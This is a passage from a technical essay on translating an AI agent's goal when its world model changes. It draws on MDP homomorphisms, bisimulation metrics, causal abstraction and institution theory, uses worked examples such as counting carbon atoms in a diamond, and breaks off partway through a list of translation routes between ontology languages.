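Kosoy (2019), in *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*, addresses the problem by restricting which goals are allowed. Kosoy replaces a model's states with "instrumental states", defined entirely by the observations that would follow from each course of action. A goal assigns rewards to these states, so it applies to any ontology that predicts observations. If a state is indistinguishable from a lottery between two others, its reward must be the probability-weighted average of their rewards. Kosoy proves that for every such goal there is an experiment whose result gives an unbiased estimate of the reward at the moment the experiment began.

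The agent does not have to observe the reward when it earns it. In Kosoy's example, an agent shapes paperclips inside a closed box and can check them only by opening a shutter, which wrecks them. But the reward cannot depend on the diamond in the sealed box, since no experiment could detect it. The approach also has trouble with self-sacrifice. If the agent receives the same blank observation forever after it dies, every death has the same reward, and a robot bodyguard has no reason to prefer a death that saves its client.

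Kosoy doubts that de Blanc's map respects the rule about lotteries and leaves open how best to extend a goal written in one ontology to all instrumental states. One suggestion is to choose the extension with the shortest description.

### Limits of the procedure

Besides being ad hoc, the procedure is intractable for large models, as de Blanc admits. Two models that each track 20 yes-or-no facts have about a million states each, so φ alone would have about a trillion entries. The procedure also assumes that the agent keeps the same sensors and motors, that both models use time steps of the same length, and that states are discrete. De Blanc leaves these restrictions for others to remove.

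A commenter in the same online discussion thought it was premature to look for specific algorithms, because choosing an ontology involves so many hard philosophical problems. The sealed box problem partly supports this view, since no refinement of the algorithm would solve it. But the problem became this clear only because there was a specific algorithm to examine.

### When a simplified model preserves value exactly

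Research on simplifying decision problems, much of it older than de Blanc's paper, gives exact conditions under which changing the model preserves value. It mostly concerns Markov decision processes (MDPs), in which the agent sees the current state and receives a numerical reward at each step. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The value of a state under a policy is the expected sum of future rewards, with each reward multiplied by a discount factor γ below 1 for every step of delay. The optimal value is the value under the best policy.

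The main exact notion is the MDP homomorphism, which Ravindran and Barto introduced in 2001. As *Continuous MDP Homomorphisms and Homomorphic Policy Gradient* (2022) defines it, a homomorphism maps the states of a detailed model onto those of a simpler one by a function *f*, and in each state *s* maps actions by a function $g_s$. Bars mark the simpler model:

$$\bar R(f(s),g_s(a))=R(s,a)$$

$$\bar P(f(s')\mid f(s),g_s(a))=\sum_{s'':\,f(s'')=f(s')}P(s''\mid s,a)$$

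Matching actions must earn the same reward and have the same probability of leading to each group of states that *f* merges. If they do, the optimal values of the two models agree, and an optimal policy for the simple model is still optimal when carried over to the detailed one. According to *Policy Gradient Methods in the Presence of Symmetries and State Abstractions* (2023), later work extended this result from optimal policies to every policy carried over in this way. *A Contractive Feedback Semantics for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves similar results for state spaces that need not be finite. Ravindran and Barto, in *SMDP Homomorphisms*, cover processes whose actions take varying amounts of time, which is relevant to de Blanc's question about time steps.

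An agent in an ontological crisis has no rewards for its new model, so it cannot check the reward condition. It can make the condition true by giving each new state and action the reward of its old counterpart. It then only has to test the transition condition by comparing its two world models. If the test succeeds, the agent's best old plan is also best in the new model under the translated goal. But the map that swaps diamond and glass also passes this test, so the test alone cannot justify the choice of *f*. Further support might come from concepts that separately learned models share, as in work on natural latents.

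Exact homomorphisms are rare. With a reward of 1 per step at the right end and γ = 0.9, the five cells of the new corridor have optimal values of 6.56, 7.29, 8.1, 9 and 10. A four-state model has at most four different values, so there is no homomorphism from the new corridor to the old one.

If the agent already knows which new states differ in utility, it can keep those states separate from the start. *Model Minimization in Markov Decision Processes* (Dean and Givan, 1997) gives an algorithm that starts from any grouping of the states and splits the groups only as far as the dynamics require. If each initial group contained only states of equal utility, the algorithm would never put diamond states and glass states in the same group.

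Looser forms of merging can lose the best policy even when the merged situations have the same value. *Performance Guarantees for Homomorphisms Beyond Markov Decision Processes* (2018) shows that merging preserves a near-optimal deterministic policy if the merged situations agree on the value of each action, but not, in general, if they agree only on the value of the state, because two situations can be equally good and still require different actions.

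### Bounds for models that match only roughly

In research on MDPs, bisimulation has a stricter meaning than de Blanc's. Two states are bisimilar if every action earns the same reward in both and has the same probability of leading to each class of bisimilar states. Diamond and glass would not be bisimilar, because their rewards differ. But the definition is sensitive to even tiny changes in probability. In *Metrics for Finite Markov Decision Processes*, Ferns, Panangaden and Precup (2012) give an example in which two states lead to a slightly rewarding state with probabilities *p* and *q*. The two states are bisimilar only if *p* and *q* are exactly equal.

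Ferns and colleagues therefore replace the yes-or-no test with a distance. In a common version, which Tao, Xu and You (2025), in *A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes*, extend to states *s* and *s′* of two separate models, the distance satisfies

$$d(s,s')=\max_a\big\{|R_1(s,a)-R_2(s',a)|+\gamma\,W_d(P_1(\cdot\mid s,a),P_2(\cdot\mid s',a))\big\}$$

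The Wasserstein distance $W_d$ is the smallest average distance, measured by *d*, that probability must be moved to turn one distribution of next states into the other. Tao and colleagues prove that the optimal values of two states never differ by more than the distance *d* between them. They also consider an agent that keeps an old policy and chooses actions using a map *f* from new states to old ones, like de Blanc's. If the policy was optimal in the old model, its loss compared with the best new policy is at most $2/(1-\gamma)$ times the largest distance between a new state and its old counterpart.

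For the corridor with the right-end goal, this guarantee is uninformative. With γ = 0.9, the distance between the two right ends is about 2.5, although both have a value of 10. This is because the maximum over actions allows for an agent that walks all the way left and then back, which takes one step less in the shorter corridor. For any map, the bound on the loss is above 76, although no value exceeds 10. The actual loss is zero, because always walking right is optimal in both corridors.

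A version of the distance for a single policy does much better. For the policy of always walking right, and a map that sends the middle cell to old cell 2, the largest distance is 0.81, which is exactly the gap between the two models' values for cell 2. But the guarantee covers only that policy, and an agent with a new model will usually want to look for a better policy.

Tao and colleagues also describe a version for models with different actions, which addresses part of de Blanc's question about new motors. Their bounds become infinite as γ approaches 1, so they don't cover agents that value the far future as much as the present. *Game-Theoretic Foundations for Undiscounted Bisimulation Metrics* (Zurek, Chen and Hanna, 2026) defines the distance for that case as the value of a game. One player picks an action in one of two states to expose a difference in rewards, and the second player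 answers with the best match from the other state. The distance bounds differences in total reward when the best total is finite. For long-run average reward, it bounds the relative advantage of starting in one state over another, provided the best achievable average is the same from every state. However, the bound is useless when the distance is infinite, which can happen.

Finding a good simplification can also take a lot of computation. Even-Dar and Mansour show in *Approximate Equivalence of Markov Decision Processes* that one can decide in polynomial time whether two MDPs are exactly equivalent, but that finding the smallest approximately equivalent MDP is NP-hard. Probably no efficient method for finding it always succeeds.

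### Causal abstraction

A causal model describes the world with variables and the mechanisms that set them, and predicts what happens when someone intervenes to change a variable. Causal abstraction relates a detailed causal model to a coarser one, using a map τ from detailed states to coarse ones and a map ω from detailed interventions to coarse ones. *Causal Optimal Transport of Abstractions* (2023) gives the basic condition, called an exact transformation, that intervening and then abstracting must lead to the same result as abstracting and then intervening.

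This is enough to carry a utility function. If *U* scores the states of the coarse model, then for every intervention ι that the condition covers,

$$E[U(\tau(X))\mid do(\iota)]=E[U(X')\mid do(\omega(\iota))]$$

where *X* and *X′* are the states of the detailed and coarse models. Let the coarse model be the old one and the detailed model the new one. The translated goal then gives every covered action the same expected utility as its old counterpart, so it ranks them in the same order. It carries no such promise for an action outside the covered set, such as one that only the new model can describe.

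The condition does not guarantee that τ connects the right things. Beckers and Halpern (2018), in *Abstracting Causal Models*, construct two unrelated models that are each an exact transformation of the other by choosing convenient probabilities. *Neural Causal Abstractions* (2024) shows that one can often rearrange values of equal probability and still have an exact transformation. This is much like exchanging diamond and glass. If a goal assigned different utilities to those values, each arrangement would give a different translation.

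Beckers and Halpern respond with stricter definitions. One requires that for every choice of probabilities in the detailed model, some choice in the coarse model makes the transformation exact, so a match that holds only for particular probabilities no longer qualifies. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) notes that published definitions also differ on whether τ must map at least one detailed state to each coarse state. This difference matters when a goal's best outcome is an old state that no new state maps to. The translated utility would still be defined for every new state, but the agent could never achieve that outcome.

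Even the stricter definitions compare one model with another, not with the world. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) gives an example where a model correctly predicts the effects of interventions, but an abstraction of it that meets one of these definitions does not. The paper argues that one must first specify which real actions count as which interventions. De Blanc's procedure takes this correspondence as given for the agent's motors, since both models use the same list of actions.

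## Keeping truth fixed when the vocabulary changes

De Blanc's method compares how two models behave, without using the programmers' wording of the goal, while logicians start from that wording. Suppose a goal consists of sentences in an old vocabulary, and somebody has proposed a new term for each old one. Institution theory gives a precise sense in which the translated sentences are true in the same situations as the originals.

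Goguen and Burstall developed institution theory for software specification in *Institutions* (1992). Computer scientists were writing specifications in a growing number of logics, and Goguen and Burstall wanted results that would hold in any logic. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Institution Theory*, the name was half a joke about the conferences and user groups that had grown up around rival formalisms. Ontology engineers have since adopted the theory. Mossakowski and Kutz use it in *The Onto-Logical Translation Graph* to describe first-order logic, relational database schemas and OWL, the standard ontology language of the web.

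### Four parts and one condition

An institution has four parts:

1. Signatures. A signature is the list of non-logical symbols, such as names and predicates, that a theory may use. A signature morphism maps each symbol of one signature to a symbol of another.
2. Sentences. Each signature has its own set of sentences, and a signature morphism translates them, usually by replacing the symbols.
3. Structures. A structure interprets a signature in a way that makes each sentence true or false. Logicians call it a model.
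4. A truth relation, which records which sentences are true in which structures.

The easiest example comes from propositional logic, where each symbol is either true or false. In *Using Institutions for the Study of Qualitative and Quantitative Conditional Logics*, Beierle and Kern-Isberner use an old signature with the symbols "scholar", "not married" and "single", and a new one with "student", "young" and "unmarried". Their morphism maps "scholar" to "student", and both "not married" and "single" to "unmarried".

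Suppose a new structure describes a young, married student, so "student" and "young" are true and "unmarried" is false. Its reduct is the old structure in which each old symbol has the truth value of the new symbol it maps to. "Scholar" is true in the reduct because "student" is true, and "not married" and "single" are false because "unmarried" is false. Nothing in the reduct corresponds to "young", because no old symbol maps to it.

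The old sentence "scholar and not single" translates to "student and not unmarried". The translation is true in the new structure and the original is true in the reduct. The satisfaction condition requires this agreement for every signature morphism σ, every old sentence φ and every new structure *M′*:

$$M'\models\sigma(\varphi)\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad M'|_\sigma\models\varphi$$

The sign ⊨ means that the sentence on its right is true in the structure on its left, and $M'|_\sigma$ is the reduct. Goguen and Burstall's slogan for the condition is "Truth is invariant under change of notation." In propositional logic, the condition holds for a single symbol because of how the reduct is built. It also holds for whole sentences, because "and", "or" and "not" combine the truth values of their parts in the same way in both structures.

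A change of vocabulary translates sentences from the old vocabulary to the new one but maps structures from new to old, the same direction in which de Blanc's map φ takes states. The reduct, which maps the structures, plays the same role as φ when every entry of φ is 0 or 1.

A translation can meet the satisfaction condition and still make a goal impossible to achieve. Suppose an agent wants to recruit people who are unmarried but not single, because they live with a partner. Under the morphism above, its goal becomes "unmarried and not unmarried", which is well defined but describes no one. The satisfaction condition holds because the original sentence is also false in every reduct. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an abstract example in which merging two symbols turns a harmless sentence into a contradiction.

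Some computer scientists have argued that the condition is too strong, and that it is enough for the original sentence to be true in the reduct whenever its translation is true in the new structure. An agent with such a translation would never count a failure as a success, but it might fail to recognise a success. In a logic where the translation of "not φ" is the negation of the translation of φ, the weaker condition is equivalent to the stronger one, because applying it to "not φ" gives the converse.

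### Counting the carbon atoms in a diamond

First-order logic adds individual things, relations between them and quantifiers such as "every" and "some". It can therefore express a version of Yudkowsky's diamond goal. Let the old signature have a predicate Carbon, which applies to one atom, and a relation Bonded, which holds between two. An atom *x* counts towards the goal if it satisfies

$$D(x)=\mathrm{Carbon}(x)\wedge\exists^{=4}y\,\big(y\neq x\wedge\mathrm{Carbon}(y)\wedge\mathrm{Bonded}(x,y)\big)$$

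where $\exists^{=4}y$ means "there are exactly four *y* such that". The utility of a structure is the number of atoms that satisfy *D*.

The new signature has no symbol for carbon. It has a predicate for each number of protons, a predicate for each number of neutrons, and a relation between two atoms that share an electron pair. The natural image for Bonded is "shares an electron pair", and the simplest one for Carbon is "has six protons".

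Given a new structure *M′*, the agent takes the reduct and applies its old utility function:

$$U'(M')=U(M'|_\sigma)$$

The satisfaction condition is about sentences, but it also applies to a numerical utility because first-order logic can express each count as a sentence, such as "exactly 995 atoms satisfy *D*". If that sentence is true in the reduct, its translation is true in the new structure. The agent therefore gets the same total whether it counts in the reduct or translates *D* and counts in the new structure.

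Now take a diamond of 1,000 atoms that repeats in every direction, so it has no surface and every atom has four neighbours. One atom is carbon-13, which has six protons and seven neutrons, and the other 999 are carbon-12, with six of each. If Carbon means "six protons", all 1,000 atoms are carbon in the reduct and have four carbon neighbours, so the utility is 1,000.

If Carbon instead means "six protons and six neutrons", the odd atom is not carbon. Its four neighbours are still carbon, but each has only three carbon neighbours, so they don't count either, and the utility is 995.

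| Meaning of Carbon | Carbon atoms in the reduct | Atoms the goal counts |
|---|---|---|
| Six protons | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Six protons and six neutrons | 999 | 995 |
| Seven protons | 0 | 0 |

All three translations satisfy the condition, including the last, under which Carbon means nitrogen. We can use institution theory to prove that a translation preserves truth, but not to choose between translations that do. A later section discusses how one could make that choice, which affects what the agent does. The agent has a reason to purify its diamonds if Carbon means carbon-12, because replacing the one odd atom raises the utility by five, but not if Carbon means any atom with six protons.

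### Mapping a symbol to a formula

"Has six protons" is a single symbol of the new signature, so an ordinary signature morphism can map Carbon to it. "Has six protons and has six neutrons" is a formula that combines two symbols, so mapping a symbol to it requires a derived signature morphism, which can map symbols to formulas or other compound expressions.

*What Is a Derived Signature Morphism?* (Mossakowski, Krumnack and Maibaum, 2015) describes three ways to construct such a morphism. The most familiar is to add a symbol and its definition to the new signature. Here the symbol would be Carbon12, defined to apply to exactly those atoms with six protons and six neutrons. An ordinary signature morphism then maps Carbon to Carbon12. To find the reduct of a new structure, one works out which atoms are Carbon12 and then looks up each old symbol as before.

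This works because the definition allows only one interpretation of Carbon12 in any given structure. Suppose a programmer wrote only that every Carbon12 atom has six protons. Carbon12 could then apply to all 1,000 atoms in the diamond above, to none of them, or to any selection. Each choice gives a different reduct, and the utility could be anywhere from 0 to 1,000. As Mossakowski and colleagues point out, reducts would still exist but would no longer be unique. An incomplete definition therefore brings back the original problem, in which the agent's utility function has no definite value.

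Formulas also help when two vocabularies divide up the same information differently. In one of the paper's examples, a database of people has a column for gender, while another has separate tables for men and women. The two databases have no matching symbols, but a query on the first can define the tables of the second. The same method can derive people's ages from their dates of birth.

### Whether the old axioms still hold

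So far the old vocabulary has had no axioms. Adding axioms to a signature makes it a theory. A translation between theories, called a theory interpretation, is a signature morphism that must also turn every old axiom into a statement that follows from the new theory. Goguen and Burstall prove that checking the axioms is enough, because everything that follows from them then carries over.

A theory interpretation guarantees that every structure the new theory allows has a reduct that obeys the old axioms, so a utility function written only for structures that obey those axioms will always receive input it can handle. Proofs also carry over, so if the agent had proved from its old theory that one arrangement of atoms contains more diamond than another, the translated conclusion follows from the new theory.

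The test can also eliminate bad translations. Suppose the old theory has the axiom that no carbon atom bonds to more than four others. Then "carbon" can't be translated as "atom with sixteen protons", because that is sulphur, and the new theory allows sulphur atoms with six bonds. But translating "carbon" as nitrogen passes the test, because nitrogen doesn't form more than four bonds either. If this is the old theory's only axiom about carbon, it isn't enough to distinguish carbon from nitrogen.

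More axioms would help, but different axioms might favor different translations. John Dalton's atomic theory assumed that all atoms of an element weigh the same. If the old theory includes that axiom, "six protons" fails, because carbon-13 is heavier than carbon-12, while "six protons and six neutrons" passes. An axiom that every atom belongs to one of the listed elements has the opposite effect, because carbon-13 belongs to none of them if every element means a single isotope. Chemists of the time accepted both axioms, and with both in the theory neither translation passes. The agent would have to decide which axiom to give up, and institution theory doesn't provide a way to choose. This will be common in an ontological crisis, since agents usually replace a theory because part of it was false.

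A translation can preserve every old axiom and still narrow a term unnoticed. *The Distributed Ontology, Model and Specification Language (DOL)* (Kutz, Mossakowski and Neuhaus, 2018) gives an example with two small family ontologies. The first has the classes Human and Female, and defines a woman as a human who is female. The second has Person and Woman, where Woman is a kind of Person. Mapping Human to Person and Female to Woman is a correct theory interpretation, because the old definition becomes "a woman is a person who is a woman", which is true. But the first ontology allows a mare to be female, and in the second a mare is not a woman. A goal about female animals would therefore become a goal about women.

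### Whether the new theory adds conclusions in old terms

A theory interpretation preserves the old theory's conclusions. If the new theory also proves nothing in the old terms that the old theory did not, it is a conservative extension of the old one.

Kutz and colleagues illustrate this with an ontology of birds. The old version contains the axioms that penguins are birds and birds are living. An extension adds the term "animal" and the axioms that birds are animals and animals are living. This extension is conservative because nothing new follows about birds, penguins or living things. If the old version had contained only the axiom that penguins are birds, the same addition would not be conservative, because it would imply that birds are living, a new conclusion in old terms.

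Suppose an agent with the shorter theory had the goal of making nonliving birds, such as wooden duck decoys. Once it adopts the extension, its theory allows no structure containing such a bird. The utility function still works, but every decoy the agent could carve now has a utility of zero. The axioms are compatible with saying either that the agent learned that birds are alive or that the word "bird" acquired a narrower meaning.

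A stricter definition requires that every structure the old theory allows be the reduct of some structure the new theory allows. This guarantee is more useful for a goal because the new theory then rules out none of the outcomes the old utility function could score, including the best one. An extension that is conservative in this sense also adds no conclusions in the old vocabulary. The converse holds in propositional logic, but Kutz and colleagues give a counterexample in a description logic, one of the family of logics on which OWL is based. In that logic, a new theory can exclude an old structure even though no sentence in the old vocabulary expresses what it excludes.

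Demanding conservative extensions from an agent that does science would be a mistake, because many discoveries show that something people had thought possible is not. An inventor who wants a perpetual motion machine and then learns thermodynamics has as clear a goal as before, but can no longer expect to achieve it. Conservative extension is therefore more useful as a check than as a requirement. When a new theory does not conservatively extend the old one, someone should find out whether it has corrected a belief or changed the meaning of a term.

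### Where the map comes from

Institution theory assumes that somebody has already supplied a signature morphism. In propositional logic, every function from old symbols to new ones is a signature morphism and meets the satisfaction condition. There are 27 such functions between the two signatures about scholars and students, and 10⁴⁰ from 20 old symbols to 100 new ones.

There may also be no suitable morphism. First-order morphisms preserve the number of arguments a predicate takes, so Bonded can't be mapped into a signature without a two-place relation. A derived morphism can map it to a formula instead, but this only helps if some formula has the right meaning. For a goal about witches, one could map "witch" to a formula that is never true. The reduct of every new structure would then contain no witches, so all outcomes would have the same utility and the agent would have no reason to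 prefer one over another.

The alternative is to leave a symbol without an image. *Generic partiality for 3/2-institutions* (2017) gives a general method for extending ordinary institutions to handle signature morphisms that map only some of the symbols, and the effects of this on sentences and structures. One application is merging different changes to the same software. An agent could use such a map to carry over the parts of its goal that still have meaning and set aside the sentences about witches. Somebody would still have to decide what to do with those sentences.

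Another limit is that a reduct can only contain objects that are already in the new structure. In the examples above, the reduct and the new structure contain the same atoms, and only the labels differ. De Blanc's agent had a harder problem, because its quantum model might contain no atoms at all. A new structure made of fields has no reduct made of atoms until someone defines an atom in terms of fields, which is most of the task of translating between the two models.

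The theory also needs symbols to map. *Carnap, Goguen, and the Hyperontologies*, by Kutz, Mossakowski and Lücke, rejects the idea of one ontology that suits every purpose, which would make translation unnecessary. It treats an ontology as a logical theory, which is accurate for an anatomy vocabulary with written axioms. But a neural network that has learned to predict its inputs has no list of predicates. To apply a signature morphism to it, someone would first have to extract a vocabulary from the network and check that its predictions depend on that vocabulary.

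### Degrees of truth and probabilities

Goals often come in degrees, and a utility function can represent this because it can assign any number to a reduct. Graded terms in the old vocabulary, such as "warm", are harder to handle because an ordinary structure must make them either true or false of a room.

Goguen and Burstall mention an early proposal by Brian Mayoh to allow other values than true and false. Mayoh had databases in mind, where the answer to a query may be a set of values. Diaconescu (2022), in *The Axiomatic Approach to Non-Classical Model Theory*, surveys the modern version, in which each sentence has a degree of truth in each structure. The satisfaction condition becomes an equation between degrees:

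$$\big(M'\models\sigma(\varphi)\big)=\big(M'|_\sigma\models\varphi\big)$$

If a translated sentence about warmth is true to degree 0.6 in the new structure, the original is true to degree 0.6 in the reduct. Logics with degrees of truth also have rules for combining them. *Bisimilarity and refinement for hybrid(ised) logics* (2013) includes the standard fuzzy logic on the interval from 0 to 1, where "if A then B" has degree min(1, 1 − *x* + *y*) when A has degree *x* and B has degree *y*.

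One can also reduce degrees of truth to ordinary truth by pairing each sentence with a threshold. For example, "the room is warm" paired with 0.5 is true if the room is warm to degree 0.5 or more. Diaconescu objects that this loses information about the degree to which a conclusion follows from its premises. The loss seems harmless when carrying a goal over to a new ontology, since a sentence's degree of truth is still recoverable as the highest threshold it passes. It would matter more for an agent that has to reason from premises that are true only to a degree.

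Degrees of truth differ from probabilities. A room that is warm to degree 0.6 is lukewarm, but a room with a 60% chance of being warm may turn out to be freezing. Beierle and Kern-Isberner handle probability by treating each probability distribution as a structure. A sentence in their logic pairs a propositional formula with a number, and is true in any distribution that gives the formula that probability. The reduct gives each old state the total probability of the new states that match it in the old vocabulary, so an old formula has the same probability as its translation.

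Their rule for reducts fits expected utility well. Suppose the possible structures are finite in number, and let *P*(*M* | *a*) be the total probability, after action *a*, of the new structures whose reduct is *M*. Then

$$\sum_{M'}P'(M'\mid a)\,U(M'|_\sigma)=\sum_{M}P(M\mid a)\,U(M)$$

The left side scores each new structure by its reduct. The right side first reduces the agent's predictions to the old vocabulary and then applies the old utility function. The two sides are equal because they add up the same products in a different order, so the agent ranks its actions the same way under both.

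Suppose the agent assigns a 30% chance to the doubtful atom in the 1,000-atom diamond being carbon-13 and 70% to its being carbon-12. If Carbon means "six protons", both possibilities have the same reduct, and the expected utility is 1,000. If Carbon means "six protons and six neutrons", the reducts differ, and the expected utility is 0.7 × 1,000 + 0.3 × 995 = 998.5.

These probabilities concern which atom is in the diamond. An agent may also be unsure which translation its designers would have wanted, but the satisfaction condition covers only one signature morphism at a time. The agent could give each translation a probability of one half and average the results, which gives 997.5 for the diamond that is known to contain one carbon-13 atom. This average is a compromise on a question the designers never settled, like the half-value de Blanc's method gave to the middle cell of the corridor.

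## What translations between logics preserve and lose

A signature morphism changes the terms of a goal but keeps its logic, and a new world model may need a different logic. Suppose an agent models a water tank as a list of yes-or-no facts, such as "the tank is full". It then learns to reason about plans, and its new model includes statements like "the tank is intact after any number of pump strokes". Propositional logic can only join facts with words like "and" and "not", so renaming symbols cannot give it sentences of this form. Propositional dynamic logic (PDL), a logic for reasoning about programs, includes them. *Probabilistic Epistemic Dynamic Agentive Logic* (Logan, 2026) adds probabilities to PDL to describe what an agent knows while it checks whether a program meets its specification.

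### The three maps of a comorphism

A comorphism translates one logic into another with three maps. The map Φ turns each old signature into a new one, α turns each old sentence into a new one, and β turns each new structure back into an old one. They must keep truth in step:

$$M'\models\alpha(\varphi)\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad\beta(M')\models\varphi$$

This is the satisfaction condition again, but the two sides now belong to different logics. The maps must also respect changes of vocabulary, so that renaming symbols and then translating gives the same result as translating and then renaming them.

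For example, OWL describes individuals, classes and roles, which are relations between two things. Its translation into first-order logic turns individuals into constants, classes into predicates with one argument and roles into predicates with two. The OWL sentence that every diamond is in some vault becomes

$$\forall x\,\big(\mathrm{Diamond}(x)\rightarrow\exists y\,(\mathrm{StoredIn}(x,y)\wedge\mathrm{Vault}(y))\big)$$

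A utility function carries over as before, with β in place of the reduct.

A theoroidal comorphism translates each signature into a new signature plus background axioms, and β only has to be defined for structures that satisfy those axioms. Suppose the old logic has two sorts, atoms and places, and a function that gives the place of each atom. Ordinary first-order logic has a single universe, so the translation turns the two sorts into predicates, restricts each quantifier to the right predicate, and adds the axiom that the function maps every atom to a place.

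The agent's goal is defined only if such axioms hold. If the agent later adopts a quantum model in which some atoms have no definite place, the axiom is false, so β returns no value and the utility function is undefined again.

### Grades of translation

Translations differ in how much they keep:

| Property | What it requires | What an agent could rely on |
|---|---|---|
| One-way preservation | Whatever followed before still follows after translation | Old proofs that a plan achieves the goal remain valid |
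| Faithfulness | A conclusion follows after translation exactly when it followed before | The translation alone never makes an open question look settled |
| Model-expansiveness | β reaches every old structure from some new one | No outcome that the old utility function could score disappears |
| Exactness | Structures that agree on part of a vocabulary can be combined | The agent can translate a goal in parts and reassemble it |
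| Equivalence | Faithful translations run both ways, and a sentence translated there and back is equivalent to the original | The goal does not drift, however often the agent translates it |

Mossakowski, Diaconescu and Tarlecki (2009), in *What is a Logic Translation?*, show how the first three are connected. Every comorphism preserves entailment in one direction. Suppose φ follows from some premises, and take any new structure in which the translated premises are true. Its image under β makes the original premises true, so it makes φ true, and the truth condition then makes the translation of φ true in the new structure. If β also reaches every old structure, the same reasoning works in reverse and the translation is faithful. ("Model" in "model-expansive" is the logician's word for a structure.)

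One-way preservation is of little use without a truth condition. If a translation maps every old sentence to "true", every old proof remains valid, because "true" follows from anything. But an agent that wanted a thousand diamonds in the vault would then count both that goal and the goal of having no diamonds as already achieved. Mossakowski and colleagues use this map for inconsistent logics, where everything follows from everything and the map is also faithful. It cannot be part of a comorphism from a logic with ordinary negation, because β would have to produce an old structure in which a sentence and its negation were both true.

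A translation can be model-expansive without being exact. Suppose one part of a goal concerns which atoms are in the vault, and another concerns who owns them. The agent has a new structure that describes only the atoms, and an old structure that describes both atoms and owners and agrees with the new one about the atoms. Exactness guarantees that exactly one new structure matches both, and weak exactness guarantees at least one. Without either, each part of the goal might translate well, yet a promising arrangement of the atoms might have no counterpart in the new logic that also has the right owners.

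Two logics are equivalent only if faithful translations run in both directions and undo each other, up to logical equivalence. Otherwise, translating a goal into the new logic and back may produce a different goal, even though neither translation adds or loses an entailment.

### Classical logic inside intuitionistic logic

In intuitionistic logic, a statement holds only when there is a proof or construction for it. "*p* or not *p*" is not a law of this logic, and "not not *p*" is weaker than *p*. An agent might adopt intuitionistic logic if it decided that its world model should contain only statements it can verify. If the agent then copied its old classical goal symbol by symbol, some conclusions it had relied on would no longer follow.

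In 1925 Andrey Kolmogorov found a faithful translation, which works by adding double negations throughout a sentence. With ¬ for "not" and ∨ for "or", the main clauses are

$$K(p)=\neg\neg p,\qquad K(\neg\varphi)=\neg K(\varphi),\qquad K(\varphi\vee\psi)=\neg\neg\big(K(\varphi)\vee K(\psi)\big)$$

and the clauses for "and" and "if" follow the same pattern as the one for "or". "The box holds a diamond or it does not" becomes ¬¬(¬¬*p* ∨ ¬¬¬*p*), which intuitionistic logic can prove.

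Mossakowski and colleagues explain why this works in terms of structures. An intuitionistic structure can take its truth values from a Heyting algebra, which may have values between true and false. The smallest one that does has the values 0, ½ and 1. Negating ½ gives 0, and negating again gives 1. The map β replaces each value with its double negation, which leaves a Boolean algebra, the kind classical logic uses. Every Boolean algebra is also a Heyting algebra in which double negation changes nothing, so β reaches every classical structure and the translation is faithful.

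The agent therefore keeps exactly its old conclusions, but its goal may be less demanding than it looks in the new logic. An outcome in which "the box holds a diamond" has the value ½ counts as complete success. Gerhard Gentzen's version of the translation, which *Translations* (Fernandes, 2018) includes among the well-behaved ones, also covers quantifiers. It turns "some box holds a diamond" into "not every box lacks a diamond", which an agent could establish without identifying the box. The classical goal didn't require identifying the box either, so the translation has lost nothing. A designer who wants the agent to find the box would have to add that to the goal.

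### A goal that no finite number of checks can establish

PDL can express the goal that the tank stays intact however often the pump runs as a single sentence. This goal follows from the infinite set of premises that the tank is intact now, after one stroke, after two strokes, and so on. It doesn't follow from any finite subset of them, because the tank might burst at a stroke the subset doesn't cover.

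A logic is compact if every conclusion that follows from a set of premises already follows from finitely many of them. The example shows that PDL is not compact. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Compactness Theorem* notes that classical propositional logic is compact whatever connectives it uses.

Mossakowski and colleagues use this difference to prove that PDL has no faithful translation into classical propositional logic. If there were one, the translated premises would entail the translated goal, and by compactness finitely many of them would be enough. Faithfulness would then imply that finitely many of the original premises entail the original goal, but no finite set of them does.

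The first half of this argument uses only one-way preservation, so any translation that keeps the old entailments must let some finite number of successful strokes prove the translated goal. After that many strokes, perhaps forty, an agent would consider the tank proved safe forever. A translation could avoid this false proof by giving up entailments from infinitely many premises, but the agent would then lose a guarantee it used to have.

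Richer logics keep the distinction between "so far" and "for ever", but they are harder to compute with. Logan's proof system needs an infinitary rule, which draws a conclusion from infinitely many premises, and no program can write out all of them. Logan discusses ways around this problem.

### Stronger axioms, fewer distinctions

When one logic proves more than another, it often expresses less. Mossakowski and colleagues add to PDL the axiom that a statement is true after running a program exactly when it was true before. The resulting logic proves everything PDL proves and more, but it is essentially classical propositional logic, because programs no longer change anything.

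If an agent's only goal were a machine that works after a repair but didn't work before, the agent would then be in the same position as the one that wanted nonliving birds. Its logic would allow no such machine, so it would have no reason to repair anything.

The paper measures expressiveness by faithful translation, so a logic is at least as expressive as any logic that translates faithfully into it. It compares this with consistency strength. One logic has at least the consistency strength of another if the first being consistent implies that the second is. A faithful translation carries consistency forwards, so the more expressive logic has no more consistency strength than the logic that translates into it. An inconsistent logic is the extreme case, since it proves every sentence and therefore cannot distinguish any two. Lower consistency strength does not imply greater expressiveness,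 and removing axioms may leave a logic no more expressive than before.

The effect is easier to see in a logic that keeps only half of classical negation. There, "not *p*" is false whenever *p* is true, but may be true or false when *p* is false. One can read "not *p*" as "someone has refuted *p*", assuming nobody refutes a truth. A rumour can then be true, or false and refuted, or false and unrefuted.

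Suppose an agent that reasons in a logic weaker than classical logic wants every rumour to be either true or refuted. It then adopts classical logic and leaves its sentences unchanged. This translation is a comorphism, because every classical structure is also a structure for the weaker logic. But classical negation makes every false rumour count as refuted, so the goal becomes "*p* or not *p*" for each rumour, which is true whatever anyone does. The translation is not model-expansive, because it leaves out the structures in which some rumour is neither true nor refuted and the agent still has work to do.

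Classical logic translates faithfully into the weaker logic. The translation turns "not *p*" into "if *p*, then not *p*", which is true in the weaker logic exactly when *p* is false. The weaker logic can therefore express both "false" and "refuted". The logician Jean-Yves Béziau called it a paradox that a weaker logic is more expressive. Mossakowski and colleagues reply that the weaker logic was never properly part of classical logic, because the translation that leaves its sentences unchanged is not faithful.

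They also give a theoroidal translation that keeps the distinction. It assigns a new propositional variable to every sentence of the weaker logic and adds axioms relating these variables. One axiom, for instance, rules out a rumour being both true and refuted. "Refuted" then has its own symbol, which classical negation does not affect.

### Routes between ontology languages

Mossakowski and Kutz apply these grades to the languages in which people write ontologies, and draw the translations as a graph. Their highest grade is the subinstitution, in which old and new structures match one to one and different symbols and sentences stay different. Some of the main routes are:

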